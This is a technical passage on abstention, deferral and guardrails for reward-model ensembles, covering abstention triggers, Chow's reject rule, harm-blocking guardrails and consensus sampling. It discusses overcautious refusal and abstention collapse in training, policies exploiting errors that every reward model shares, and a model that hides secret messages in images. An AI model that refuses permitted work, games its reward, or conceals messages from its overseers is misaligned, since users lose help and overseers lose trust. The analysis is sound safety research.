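The developer has to choose a fallback and a trigger for it, set the trigger's threshold on held-out data, and decide who receives the deferred cases. The fallback choice should come first, because how readily a system ought to abstain depends on how good the fallback is. A refusal does little harm when someone wants a limerick, but a stock reply with the emergency number would be better for someone describing the symptoms of a stroke.

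The fallback can also serve as a reference response. Subtracting a member's score for the fallback from its score for a candidate shows how much higher or lower the member scores the candidate.

### Three triggers

With the simplest trigger, spread, the system picks the response with the highest average score and abstains if the standard deviation of the members' scores for that response exceeds a threshold. With a unanimity trigger, the system abstains unless every member scores the same response highest. With a lower-bound trigger, it picks the response with the highest minimum score across members and abstains if that minimum is below the fallback's value.

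The table applies these triggers to the answers A, B and C from the earlier example. The threshold for the standard deviation is 0.5, and every member scores the fallback at 0.5.

| Trigger | A or B | A or C | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Abstain | Give C | Give C |
| Unanimity | Abstain | Give C | Abstain |
| Lower bound | Give A | Give C | Give C |

All three triggers let C through when A is the alternative. Its standard deviation is only 0.06, and every member scores it above both A and the fallback, yet its true value is 1.5 points below the fallback's. When B is also available, the unanimity trigger prevents the mistake, but only because four members score B above C for reasons unrelated to what is wrong with C.

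With A and B, the spread trigger makes the system abstain even though all the members give A a decent score. Applying the threshold to each response before choosing would discard B and leave A. Spread also doesn't measure quality, since a response that all five members score at −5 has zero spread. A developer who uses this trigger must also require a minimum average score.

Unanimity on the best response becomes harder to reach as the number of candidates grows. Two of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 40 per cent of the time. An ensemble of five that included these two could not be unanimous more often than that, so a system that abstains without unanimity would abstain on at least 60 per cent of prompts. Checking only whether every member prefers the candidate to the fallback is more practical, and maximality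 uses the same comparison.

The lower-bound trigger is equivalent to this test if it uses the minimum, across members, of the candidate's score minus the fallback's. This is safer than comparing their minimum scores. Suppose that four members score a candidate at 3 and the fallback at 0, while the fifth scores them at 1 and 2. The candidate's minimum score is higher than the fallback's, even though the fifth member scores the fallback higher.

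### Errors against the share of cases answered

Any threshold trades errors against coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. To set one, the developer collects held-out prompts, generates responses to them, and has people judge which responses are acceptable. For each possible threshold, the developer can then work out the coverage and the error rate among the answered cases. Developers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the error rate tolerable.

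The held-out responses have to come from the same procedure that the system will use. A threshold set on ordinary samples will be too loose for best-of-64 winners, because selection favours responses with inflated scores. If people find no errors in n answered cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 answered cases without an error, and more if the developer tried many thresholds on the same data.

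C. K. Chow published a classical rule in 1970 for deciding when to reject an input if the losses are known. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so a classifier should answer when p is above 1 − c and reject otherwise. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c depends on the input, which suits language models because a refusal is worse in some conversations than in others.

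Work on language models often expresses the same rule as a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, the threshold is again 0.8.

The rule does not require an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. This is convenient for an ensemble, whose members give a range of probabilities. If the whole range is above 0.8, the system can answer, and if the whole range is below, it should abstain. If the range includes 0.8, the credal set does not determine whether to answer, and a cautious system abstains.

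Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong and proposed using a separate threshold for each class. A developer could similarly set separate thresholds for medical questions, code and small talk.

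The rule should use the probability that a response is acceptable, not the probability that the next person prefers it. Otherwise the system would abstain whenever people were evenly split between two good answers.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) decide whether to abstain while a model is still writing its answer. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining some value in between. A small network estimates from the model's internal state how likely the finished answer is to be correct, and the model stops writing when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining. They prove that, if the estimates are exact, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing.

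On a set of olympiad problems, the Phi-3 model got 16 per cent right. When the system abstained on 90 per cent of them, 64 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 34 per cent for other methods at the same abstention rate. Per hundred problems, the system gave 6.4 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones, instead of 16 and 84. Losing about ten right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does enough harm.

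### Blocking actions that might be harmful

The triggers above treat all members alike, however well each one fits the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead assign a probability to each hypothesis about the world. Their guardrail blocks a proposed action if the probability of harm exceeds a chosen limit under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

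A hypothesis is plausible if its probability given the data is at least α times the total probability of itself and all more probable hypotheses, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. Suppose that four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and that the chance of harm under each is 0.01, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, only the first two are plausible, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. The highest chance of harm among them is 0.04, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 allows the action. With α = 0.05, the third hypothesis is also plausible, and the guardrail blocks the action because 0.5 exceeds the limit.

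The average chance of harm over all four hypotheses is 0.068, which would also block the action. Taking the worst case over a small set of hypotheses can therefore be less cautious than averaging over all of them.

The guarantee depends on P*, the probability that the true hypothesis had before any data came in. If α is less than δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the plausible set

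for every action at every time. The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely tells strongly against the truth. The chance that the true hypothesis's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so a small enough α keeps it in the set. The data need not be independent, which is useful because an agent's own actions influence what it observes. But the true hypothesis has to be among those considered.

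Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten random features, and its average reward was the number of those features that also appeared on a hidden list. The agent had to infer which of 1,024 equally likely lists was the hidden one. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so looking for high rewards was dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

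The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average over all hypotheses, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. A guarantee at the 95 per cent level would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, well into the range where the agent can do very little.

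Many of the refusals were needless, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the probability of harm. The theory requires its estimate to be at least as high as the true probability in a fraction 1 − α/P* of cases, which is no requirement once α exceeds P*. For larger values of α, the estimate was too high much more often than the theory required, but these overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. At the same values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when an action's true chance of harm was 0.5.

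Bengio and colleagues say that how to limit such overcaution is still an open problem. They suggest having the agent learn from a mentor who acts harmlessly. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already proved in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a pessimistic agent with a mentor can at least match the mentor's performance. Their agent is practical to compute only when the set of possible models is very simple.

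### Consensus sampling

Agreement between language models can also serve as a safety check, without a reward model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses defects that nobody can find by inspecting a response, such as a secret message hidden in an image. A model that hides a message gives that image a much higher probability than an ordinary model would, so comparing the models' probabilities can expose the defect.

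The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives y. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.
3. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R unsuccessful rounds.

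Suppose one safe model gives responses a and b with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a second safe model gives them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third model always gives an unsafe response u. With s = 2, the two smallest probabilities for a are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The average across all three models is one third, so each time the algorithm samples a, it has a 60 per cent chance of returning it. The same holds for b. The algorithm never returns u, because neither safe model would produce it.

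In each round, the chance of returning a given response is the average of its s smallest probabilities. Let Z be the sum of these chances over all responses, which here is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The probability of abstaining is then

(1 − Z)ᴿ,

which is 60 per cent with one round and 8 per cent with five.

The safety guarantee covers any set of unsafe responses, even one that nobody has defined. The probability that the algorithm returns something from the set is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its own probability of producing something from the set. The bound holds because the average of the s smallest probabilities for a response cannot exceed the average over any particular s models, and R rounds multiply the chance by at most R. A larger R reduces abstention but weakens the guarantee. A tenfold increase in risk is acceptable if the safe models'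 risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in twenty.

With s = 1 and unlimited rounds, consensus sampling produces the same distribution as PEPO, the ensemble version of direct preference optimization described earlier, apart from PEPO's correction for constants. PEPO keeps drawing until it accepts a response, whereas consensus sampling abstains after a limited number of failed rounds, because repeated failures suggest that the models have too little in common.

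Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, whereas consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four. Because the ordinary sources were identical and the third shared almost nothing with them, Z was about one half, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent. The results fit these predictions reasonably well for a sample of only 30 prompts.

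Different language models usually have much less in common. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between them can shrink exponentially with the length of the response, in which case the algorithm would almost always abstain. They see more promise in short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The method also fails when all the models share a fault. Their example is jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, some of which work on many models at once.

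*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance. This adds (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ to the bound on risk, where ρ is the chance that this response is unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible for large R, but how large R must be depends on Z. If Z is one in a million, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still 0.9999 after 100 rounds.

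In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the original algorithm abstained 71.8 per cent of the time and returned a safe model's response 20.4 per cent of the time. Its successor, which does not abstain, returned a safe model's response 82.9 per cent of the time, and the paper presents this as a large gain in safety. Removing abstention made the system far more useful, but it also raised the rate of potentially unsafe responses, those produced by unsafe models, from 7.8 to 17.1 per cent of all cases.

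### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Deferral helps only if whoever receives the case can judge it better than the ensemble. People can review only a small share of a large service's cases. If a system handles a million prompts a day and defers 5 per cent of them, and each review takes two minutes, the developer needs about 200 full-time reviewers. Deferring to a stronger model would cost less, but that model may also have to defer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge that is weaker and cheaper than the system it oversees must know when to ask for further guidance.

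Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this kind of deferral on comparisons between two responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter preference model on 6,766 human comparisons and measured its uncertainty by estimating how far each new pair was from the training data. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that generates reasoning before its verdict. They avoided ensembles because reward scores contain arbitrary constants, but measuring the spread in score differences would also solve that problem.

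The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on two benchmarks when the judge received the most uncertain pairs or an equal number of random ones:

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
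| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5 per cent of the pairs to the judge captured 86 per cent of the improvement from judging every pair, in a little over half the time. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 per cent captured only 69 per cent of the improvement, because many of the preference model's mistakes were confident ones. In RM-Bench's hard subset, the worse response has the more attractive style. The preference model alone was right on 44.9 per cent of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1 per cent of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the subset to 65.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for the judge alone.

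They also used the method during reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy won 28.1 per cent of comparisons when trained without the judge, 29.8 per cent when the judge received the most uncertain 18.3 per cent of pairs, and 28.5 per cent when the judge received a similar number of random pairs. These differences are small. When the judge received a random 6.4 per cent of pairs, the policy won 26.5 per cent, less than without the judge, which suggests that chance shifts the results by a point or more.

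A question can also be deferred to a less cautious model. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained several models to say "I don't know", each with a different penalty for errors. When the most cautious model abstained on a logic puzzle, the puzzle went to the next most cautious, and so on. This chain solved 88.1 per cent of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries. They also asked the same model again after it abstained, which raised one model's accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent.

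Asking again after an abstention works for puzzles, where most abstentions come from a failed attempt at a solvable problem. It would be a mistake when abstention is meant to prevent harm. If a system wrongly answers a dangerous request one time in ten and abstains otherwise, ten independent attempts will produce at least one answer about 65 per cent of the time.

### Abstention inside training

During training, an ensemble can abstain by giving no verdict on a sample. The developer may then drop the sample, but this does not teach the policy to avoid such responses. Suppose the policy generates responses A and B to a prompt, and the training algorithm reinforces each by its reward minus the average reward of the two. If the ensemble's average scores are 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, A gets −0.2 and B gets +0.2, so the policy moves towards B. If the developer drops B because the members disagree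 about it, only A is left, so its reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing. If the developer instead gives B a fallback value of 0.5, A gets +0.25 and B gets −0.25, so the policy moves towards A.

The other option is to train the policy itself to abstain, by rewarding it for saying "I don't know". Instructions alone are not enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time that the penalty for an error would be up to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, with error rates above 10 per cent. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) likewise found that raising a confidence threshold stated in the prompt barely changed how often open models abstained.

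Training has a much larger effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with the reward of +1, 0 or −λ described above, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and increased abstentions from almost nothing to 34.4 per cent. Correct answers fell from about 89 to 63 per cent, a loss of three correct answers for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not if the two matter equally.

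On the logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 20 abstained on everything. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97 per cent early in training and then fell back to about 10 per cent.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a collapse can happen. Suppose λ = 4 and the model is right 95 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 20 per cent of the time on the other half. Answering earns 0.75 on average for an easy question and −3 for a hard one. Ideally the model would answer only the easy half and average 0.375 over all questions. But if it starts by answering everything, it averages −1.125, and the quickest way to improve is to answer all questions less often. Because the same network handles both kinds of question, training it to answer fewer hard questions also makes it answer fewer easy ones.

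The model can then get stuck. If its probability of answering is σ(v), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, changing v affects the expected reward in proportion to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 at v = 0 but only 0.00005 at v = −10. A model that almost never answers gets few samples showing that answering would increase its reward. The KL penalty's pull back towards the starting point contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.125 towards 0, so training appears to be working.

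Che and colleagues reproduced this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. On 500 held-out questions that the model answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In control runs that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

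A common training method can also change the threshold. It scores each response against a group of responses to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in the group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the penalty λ, so a wrong answer counts the same whether λ is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. According to *TIAR* (2026), a reward of +1, 0 or −1 sets the same threshold, however difficult the questions are. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups in which every response abstained does not help, because those groups already had no effect on the policy.

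In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give a condition for avoiding the collapse. If "I don't know" earns a reward of b, a correct answer earns r, and the model is right with probability p when it answers, then answering earns more on average when pr > b. They tested this condition on school mathematics and on two other kinds of task in which one verdict is rewarded without being checked. No run that met the condition at the start collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below it also survived, because the model became more accurate before it would have stopped trying.

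The results of Mohamadi and colleagues confirm that the condition is not strictly necessary. At λ = 10, a model that answered every mathematics problem and got 11.4 per cent wrong would lose about 0.25 points per question, yet their model did not collapse.

Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for being correct. The system abstains only in use, when c is below the threshold. The bonus has to be greater than 1. Without it, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence earns 0.79 on average, whereas one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1. With this training, the small model's coverage rose from 47 per cent to about 80, and its accuracy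 from 43 to 69 per cent. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains a model to report its confidence, but rewards it for ranking a whole set of answers so that the system can answer as many questions as possible at a chosen level of risk.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite in their comparison. When errors carried a penalty, models trained to abstain did better than a model trained to report its confidence, although each abstaining model suited only a narrow range of penalties. A developer with a reward-model ensemble has less need to choose between the two kinds of training, because the ensemble measures uncertainty without relying on the policy's own reports. The developer can train with a spread penalty and apply the abstention threshold only at deployment, where it can be changed without retraining.

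## Choosing between a penalty and abstention

A system that is unsure about a response can lower its score or leave the decision to someone else. A simplified version of the earlier choice between A and B lets us compare these options. Answer A is worth 1.0 for certain. Answer B is worth 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The system can ask a person, who finds out what B is worth and picks the better answer, but asking subtracts 0.3 from the value of the chosen answer.

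With a strong enough penalty, the system gives A and gets 1.0. If it asks, it ends up with 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 when B is good and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when B is bad. The expected value of asking is therefore

1.7p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + p,

which is more than 1.0 when p is above 0.3. Giving B without asking is worth 3p − 1, which is more than asking only when p is above 0.85.

| p | Give A | Give B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
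| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

In the earlier example, four of the five members scored B at 2 and the fifth scored it at −1. With equal weights, p is 0.8, so asking is best and A, which the penalties favoured, is worst.

More generally, let g be the amount by which B beats A when B is good, ℓ the amount by which it falls short when B is bad, and c the cost of asking. Asking is the best option when

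p·g > c and (1 − p)·ℓ > c.

Here g is 1 and ℓ is 2. Once c reaches two thirds, no value of p makes asking worthwhile.

The reviewer also has to be accurate. If the reviewer judges B correctly only 90 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.5 + 1.1p, and the range of p for which asking is the best option shrinks from 0.3–0.85 to about 0.45–0.79. At p = 0.5, asking is not worthwhile if the reviewer is right less than 87 per cent of the time.

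### When p is uncertain too

Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Giving A is best at the bottom of this range, asking is best in the middle, and giving B is best at the top. All three options are therefore E-admissible and maximal, so the credal set alone does not determine whether to defer. Maximin selects giving A, because its lowest expected value is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for asking and −0.4 for giving B.

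That result is odd, because asking does at most 0.1 worse than the best option for any value of p, whereas A can do 0.7 worse and B 1.4 worse. Minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall, selects asking.

Reducing the loss from asking for review resolves the problem more convincingly than choosing another rule. If that loss is less than 0.2, asking beats both A and B for every p from 0.2 to 0.9, and all the rules lead to that choice.

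### "Unknown" and "bad"

A penalty gives every response a number, so training can always continue, but the number doesn't show why a response scored badly. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, B gets 0.68, and so does a dull answer that all five members score at 0.68. Checking B might show that it deserves a 2, whereas checking the dull answer would achieve nothing. Training makes the policy avoid both and leaves no record in the policy of how they differed.

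*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) offers a compromise. It leaves the reward alone and reduces how strongly an uncertain sample affects training, by multiplying the sample's effect by

S/(S + N),

where S is the variance due to real differences in reward and N is the variance due to noise in that sample's score. With S = 1, the weight is 0.8 when N is 0.25 and 0.2 when N is 4. Training then does not treat an uncertain response as bad. However, an overrated response still gets a push in the wrong direction, only a weaker one, and enough weak pushes add up.

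Abstention keeps "unknown" distinct from "bad", but it requires a safe fallback. Evaluations tend to assume one exists. Kalai and colleagues define an algorithm that always abstains as safe, and in the bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the episode simply ended if the guardrail rejected every action. Real fallbacks can do harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's database may cause more harm than one that carries on.

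Deferral also needs a reviewer, and uncertain cases take longer to review. When Xu and colleagues sent 24.1 per cent of the RewardBench pairs to the stronger judge, the whole test took 540 seconds if they sent the most uncertain pairs and 361 seconds if they sent random ones. A developer who estimates c from ordinary cases will therefore set it too low. A reviewer also cannot settle a question on which people are evenly split, so Xu and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, which they converted into a preference probability of one half.

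Finally, a system that can abstain needs a limit on how often it does so. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on mathematics problems with the reward of +1, 0 or −λ described earlier. The model was initially right about 70 per cent of the time, so answering and abstaining earned the same average reward at λ = 2.34. After training, it abstained on 1 to 3 per cent of new problems when the penalty was a quarter of that value, and on at least 99 per cent when it was four times that value, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

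*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this problem in models that search for information. It bases the reward for refusing each question on how likely the model originally was to answer it correctly, then subtracts a penalty that varies by batch to keep the policy from collapsing.

In practice, the limit can be a review budget, but the developer then has to decide which cases to send to reviewers. Review is most useful where the answer is likely to change the decision and the change matters, and these aren't always the cases with the most spread. In the example, B's variance is greatest at p = 0.5, where asking gains 0.2 over the best alternative. The gain is greatest at p = 2/3, where A and B are equally good on average and asking gains 0.37.

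### A theory for each

The best-known argument for maximin comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, consider options whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. For an ensemble, the state is which member is right. They assume that a person can compare any two options, which is called completeness, and that the comparisons are transitive and continuous. They add three further conditions:

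- Monotonicity: an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same certain payoff does not change which one is preferred.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when they rank options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The responses scored (2, 0) and (0, 2) earlier illustrate uncertainty aversion because each has a lowest expected reward of 0, but an even mixture of the two has 1.

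The theorem covers the minimum score and, when c is small, the standard-deviation penalty, because each is the lowest expected reward over some credal set. It does not cover the variance penalty, which can lower a response's reward when one ensemble member's score rises and so violates monotonicity.

Truman Bewley, another economist, dropped completeness. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) counts one option as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, so many pairs of options have no ranking. To explain what people do in such cases, Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that a person stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better in this sense. Inertia offered an explanation for why wages are rigid and why people who disagree seldom bet with each other, which economists had struggled to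 explain.

Abstention with a fixed fallback follows the same rule if the fallback is the status quo. The system gives a response only if every ensemble member scores it above the fallback.

The two theories can lead to opposite actions when the status quo is risky. Suppose an agent is partway through a task, and one ensemble member scores continuing at 3 and another at −2, while both score an alternative at 0. Under maximin, the agent switches to the alternative, because its worst score is 0 and the worst score for continuing is −2. Under Bewley's rule, the agent continues, because the two members don't agree that the alternative is better. Bewley draws the same contrast for insurance: people who follow maximin would be eager to buy it, while people who follow the status-quo rule might decline.

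*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a useful test for telling incompleteness from indifference, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. If A and another answer were exactly equal, raising A's value from 1.0 to 1.05 would make A better. But when p may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the same increase leaves the choice between A and asking unsettled.

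### Objections and replies

Critics usually complain that maximin is too cautious. In the example, it gives A whether the top of the range for p is 0.9 or 0.999, because only the bottom of the range affects the result. A defender can reply that the range was too wide. If the developer can justify raising the bottom from 0.2 to 0.35, the maximin choice changes from A to asking. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable where one expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction, which few developers believe about every prompt.

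Requiring agreement before acting can also be too cautious. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that consensus sampling discards the answer of a lone "genius" model, but they accept this loss because that model might be malicious. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that became a US standard and looked like the best design of its time, but the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in it. This is a good reason for caution when somebody may have tampered with a model, but it is less persuasive when a bad answer would do little harm.

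A more serious objection to Bewley's rule is that the choice depends on the default. With p between 0.2 and 0.9, none of the three options beats another throughout the range. A system therefore keeps its default, whether that is A, B or asking, even though B may be worth −1. Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it, so the rule gives no reason to trust a default. However, developers can choose a fallback for each kind of request and test it beforehand, whereas people mostly inherit their status quo. Maximin avoids this weakness because it ranks the three options the same way whatever the default.

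Another common objection to incomplete preferences is that they allow a "money pump", a series of trades that is sure to leave someone worse off. Suppose that a system holds A and is willing to trade it for B, since neither is better throughout the range. For the same reason, it may then trade B for a version of A worth 0.1 less than the original. Bewley replies that inertia prevents this. The system would refuse to trade A for B because B is not clearly better, so the second trade would never arise.

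But inertia can also make a system miss a certain gain. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets offered one after the other. The first wins $15 if an event occurs and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second reverses these payoffs, so together they pay $5 for certain. If the event's probability may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, each bet alone has a negative lower expectation. A system that doesn't expect the second offer therefore declines both bets, under maximin as well as the status-quo rule. If it knows that both offers are coming, it can accept the pair under either rule.

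Bewley gives an example in which ignoring even an unlikely future offer is a mistake. A person will earn either 3 or 5 next year and can borrow against that income now. The chance of the lower income is between one in six and one in three. There is also a small chance that the person will later be offered insurance that pays 2 if income is low and costs 1 if it is high. With the preferences Bewley assumes, someone who ignores this possibility may reasonably borrow 2. If the offer then comes, insurance is not better under every probability in the range, so the person declines it. Yet planning to borrow slightly more and buy some insurance if it was offered would have been better under every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was.

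Bewley answers that nobody can foresee everything, so a sensible person makes approximate plans and changes them only for a clear improvement. This is fair for a whole human life, but the developer of an agent with a defined task can do better by having it compare whole plans, including the option of asking later. For example, an agent that knows a reviewer will be available in an hour can do the reversible work first.

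### Optimizing towards agreement

Training with a spread penalty pushes the policy towards responses on which the ensemble members agree. Training with an abstention trigger does the same if the policy gets a low fallback reward whenever the trigger fires. In both cases, the policy can earn a high reward with good answers or with answers like C, which every member overrates.

A penalty lowers a response's score for any disagreement among the reward models, while an abstention trigger has no effect until disagreement reaches a threshold. Suppose one response has an average score of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and another has an average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A trigger with a threshold of 0.5 accepts both, so the policy learns to prefer the first. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty reduces the scores to 1.11 and 1.30, so the policy learns to prefer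 the second. Policies trained with a trigger are therefore likely to produce many responses whose disagreement is just below the threshold.

A developer who applies the abstention trigger only at deployment avoids this pressure during training, but choosing among many candidates brings some of it back. Shared errors like C do not set off the trigger. If one response in a thousand is such an error, with a higher average score than any honest answer, a best-of-64 system will draw at least one on 6 per cent of prompts, and a best-of-1,000 system on 63 per cent.

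Deferral also leaves errors that the members share uncorrected, because reviewers see only the cases on which the members disagree. If reviewers overturn fewer and fewer responses, a developer might conclude that the system is improving, even while shared errors become more common among the responses that nobody checks.

### The lack of direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared a spread penalty with abstention using the same reward-model ensemble. Xu and colleagues compared uncertainty-based deferral with random deferral and with no deferral, but not with a penalty.

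The closest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. Two methods from 2020, *MOPO* and *MOReL*, train an ensemble of models to predict what each action would do, then train a policy in a simulation built from those models. *MOPO* subtracts a penalty for the models' uncertainty from the reward. *MOReL* ends a simulated run with a large negative reward when any two models disagree by more than a threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two methods as otherwise similar.

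*MOPO* reports that penalties based on uncertainty did much better than no penalty. Comparisons between penalizing and halting are harder to interpret. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the released code for MOReL lacks the halting state described in the MOReL paper and seems to use a quite different halting penalty. Comparisons based on published scores may therefore not have compared halting with penalizing.

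In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote both methods in a single codebase and tested them with eight other algorithms on nine datasets. On the six datasets that did not involve simulated walking or running, neither method ranked above sixth out of ten, and neither beat copying the recorded actions. They then kept MOPO's simulated world but trained the policy with a different algorithm, which did better than MOPO on six of the nine datasets and about as well on the other three. The training algorithm may matter as much as how one handles disagreement.

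Even if one method had clearly won, the result would have shown little about deferral, because MOReL doesn't pass uncertain cases to anyone. Uncertainty sets off a trigger, but the large negative reward that follows makes it a penalty with a sudden step. A proper comparison would use the same ensemble for both methods and count reviewers' time against the deferring system.

### Volume, stakes and the price of review

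Without such experiments, the break-even conditions are the best guide. A penalty suits training runs with millions of samples, because people cannot check them all. In the training run by Xu and colleagues, sending 18.3 per cent of the pairs to a judge took 21,363 calls, for only about 20,000 prompts. A person spending two minutes on each call would need about 700 hours, and a new training run would need new judgements. A penalty can also be wrong about individual samples and still work if it is right on average.

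A single irreversible action is different, since later successes do not make up for a bad outcome. Suppose B would do serious damage if it turned out badly, so that ℓ is 100 instead of 2. With c = 0.3, giving B without asking is then best only if p is above 0.997. A larger ℓ does not change the choice between asking and giving A, which depends on g. If A is safe and nearly as good as the best B could offer, the system should give A without asking the reviewer. Deferral is most valuable when the risky action could do great harm or great good, as with a drastic but possibly life-saving treatment. Waiting must also be safe.

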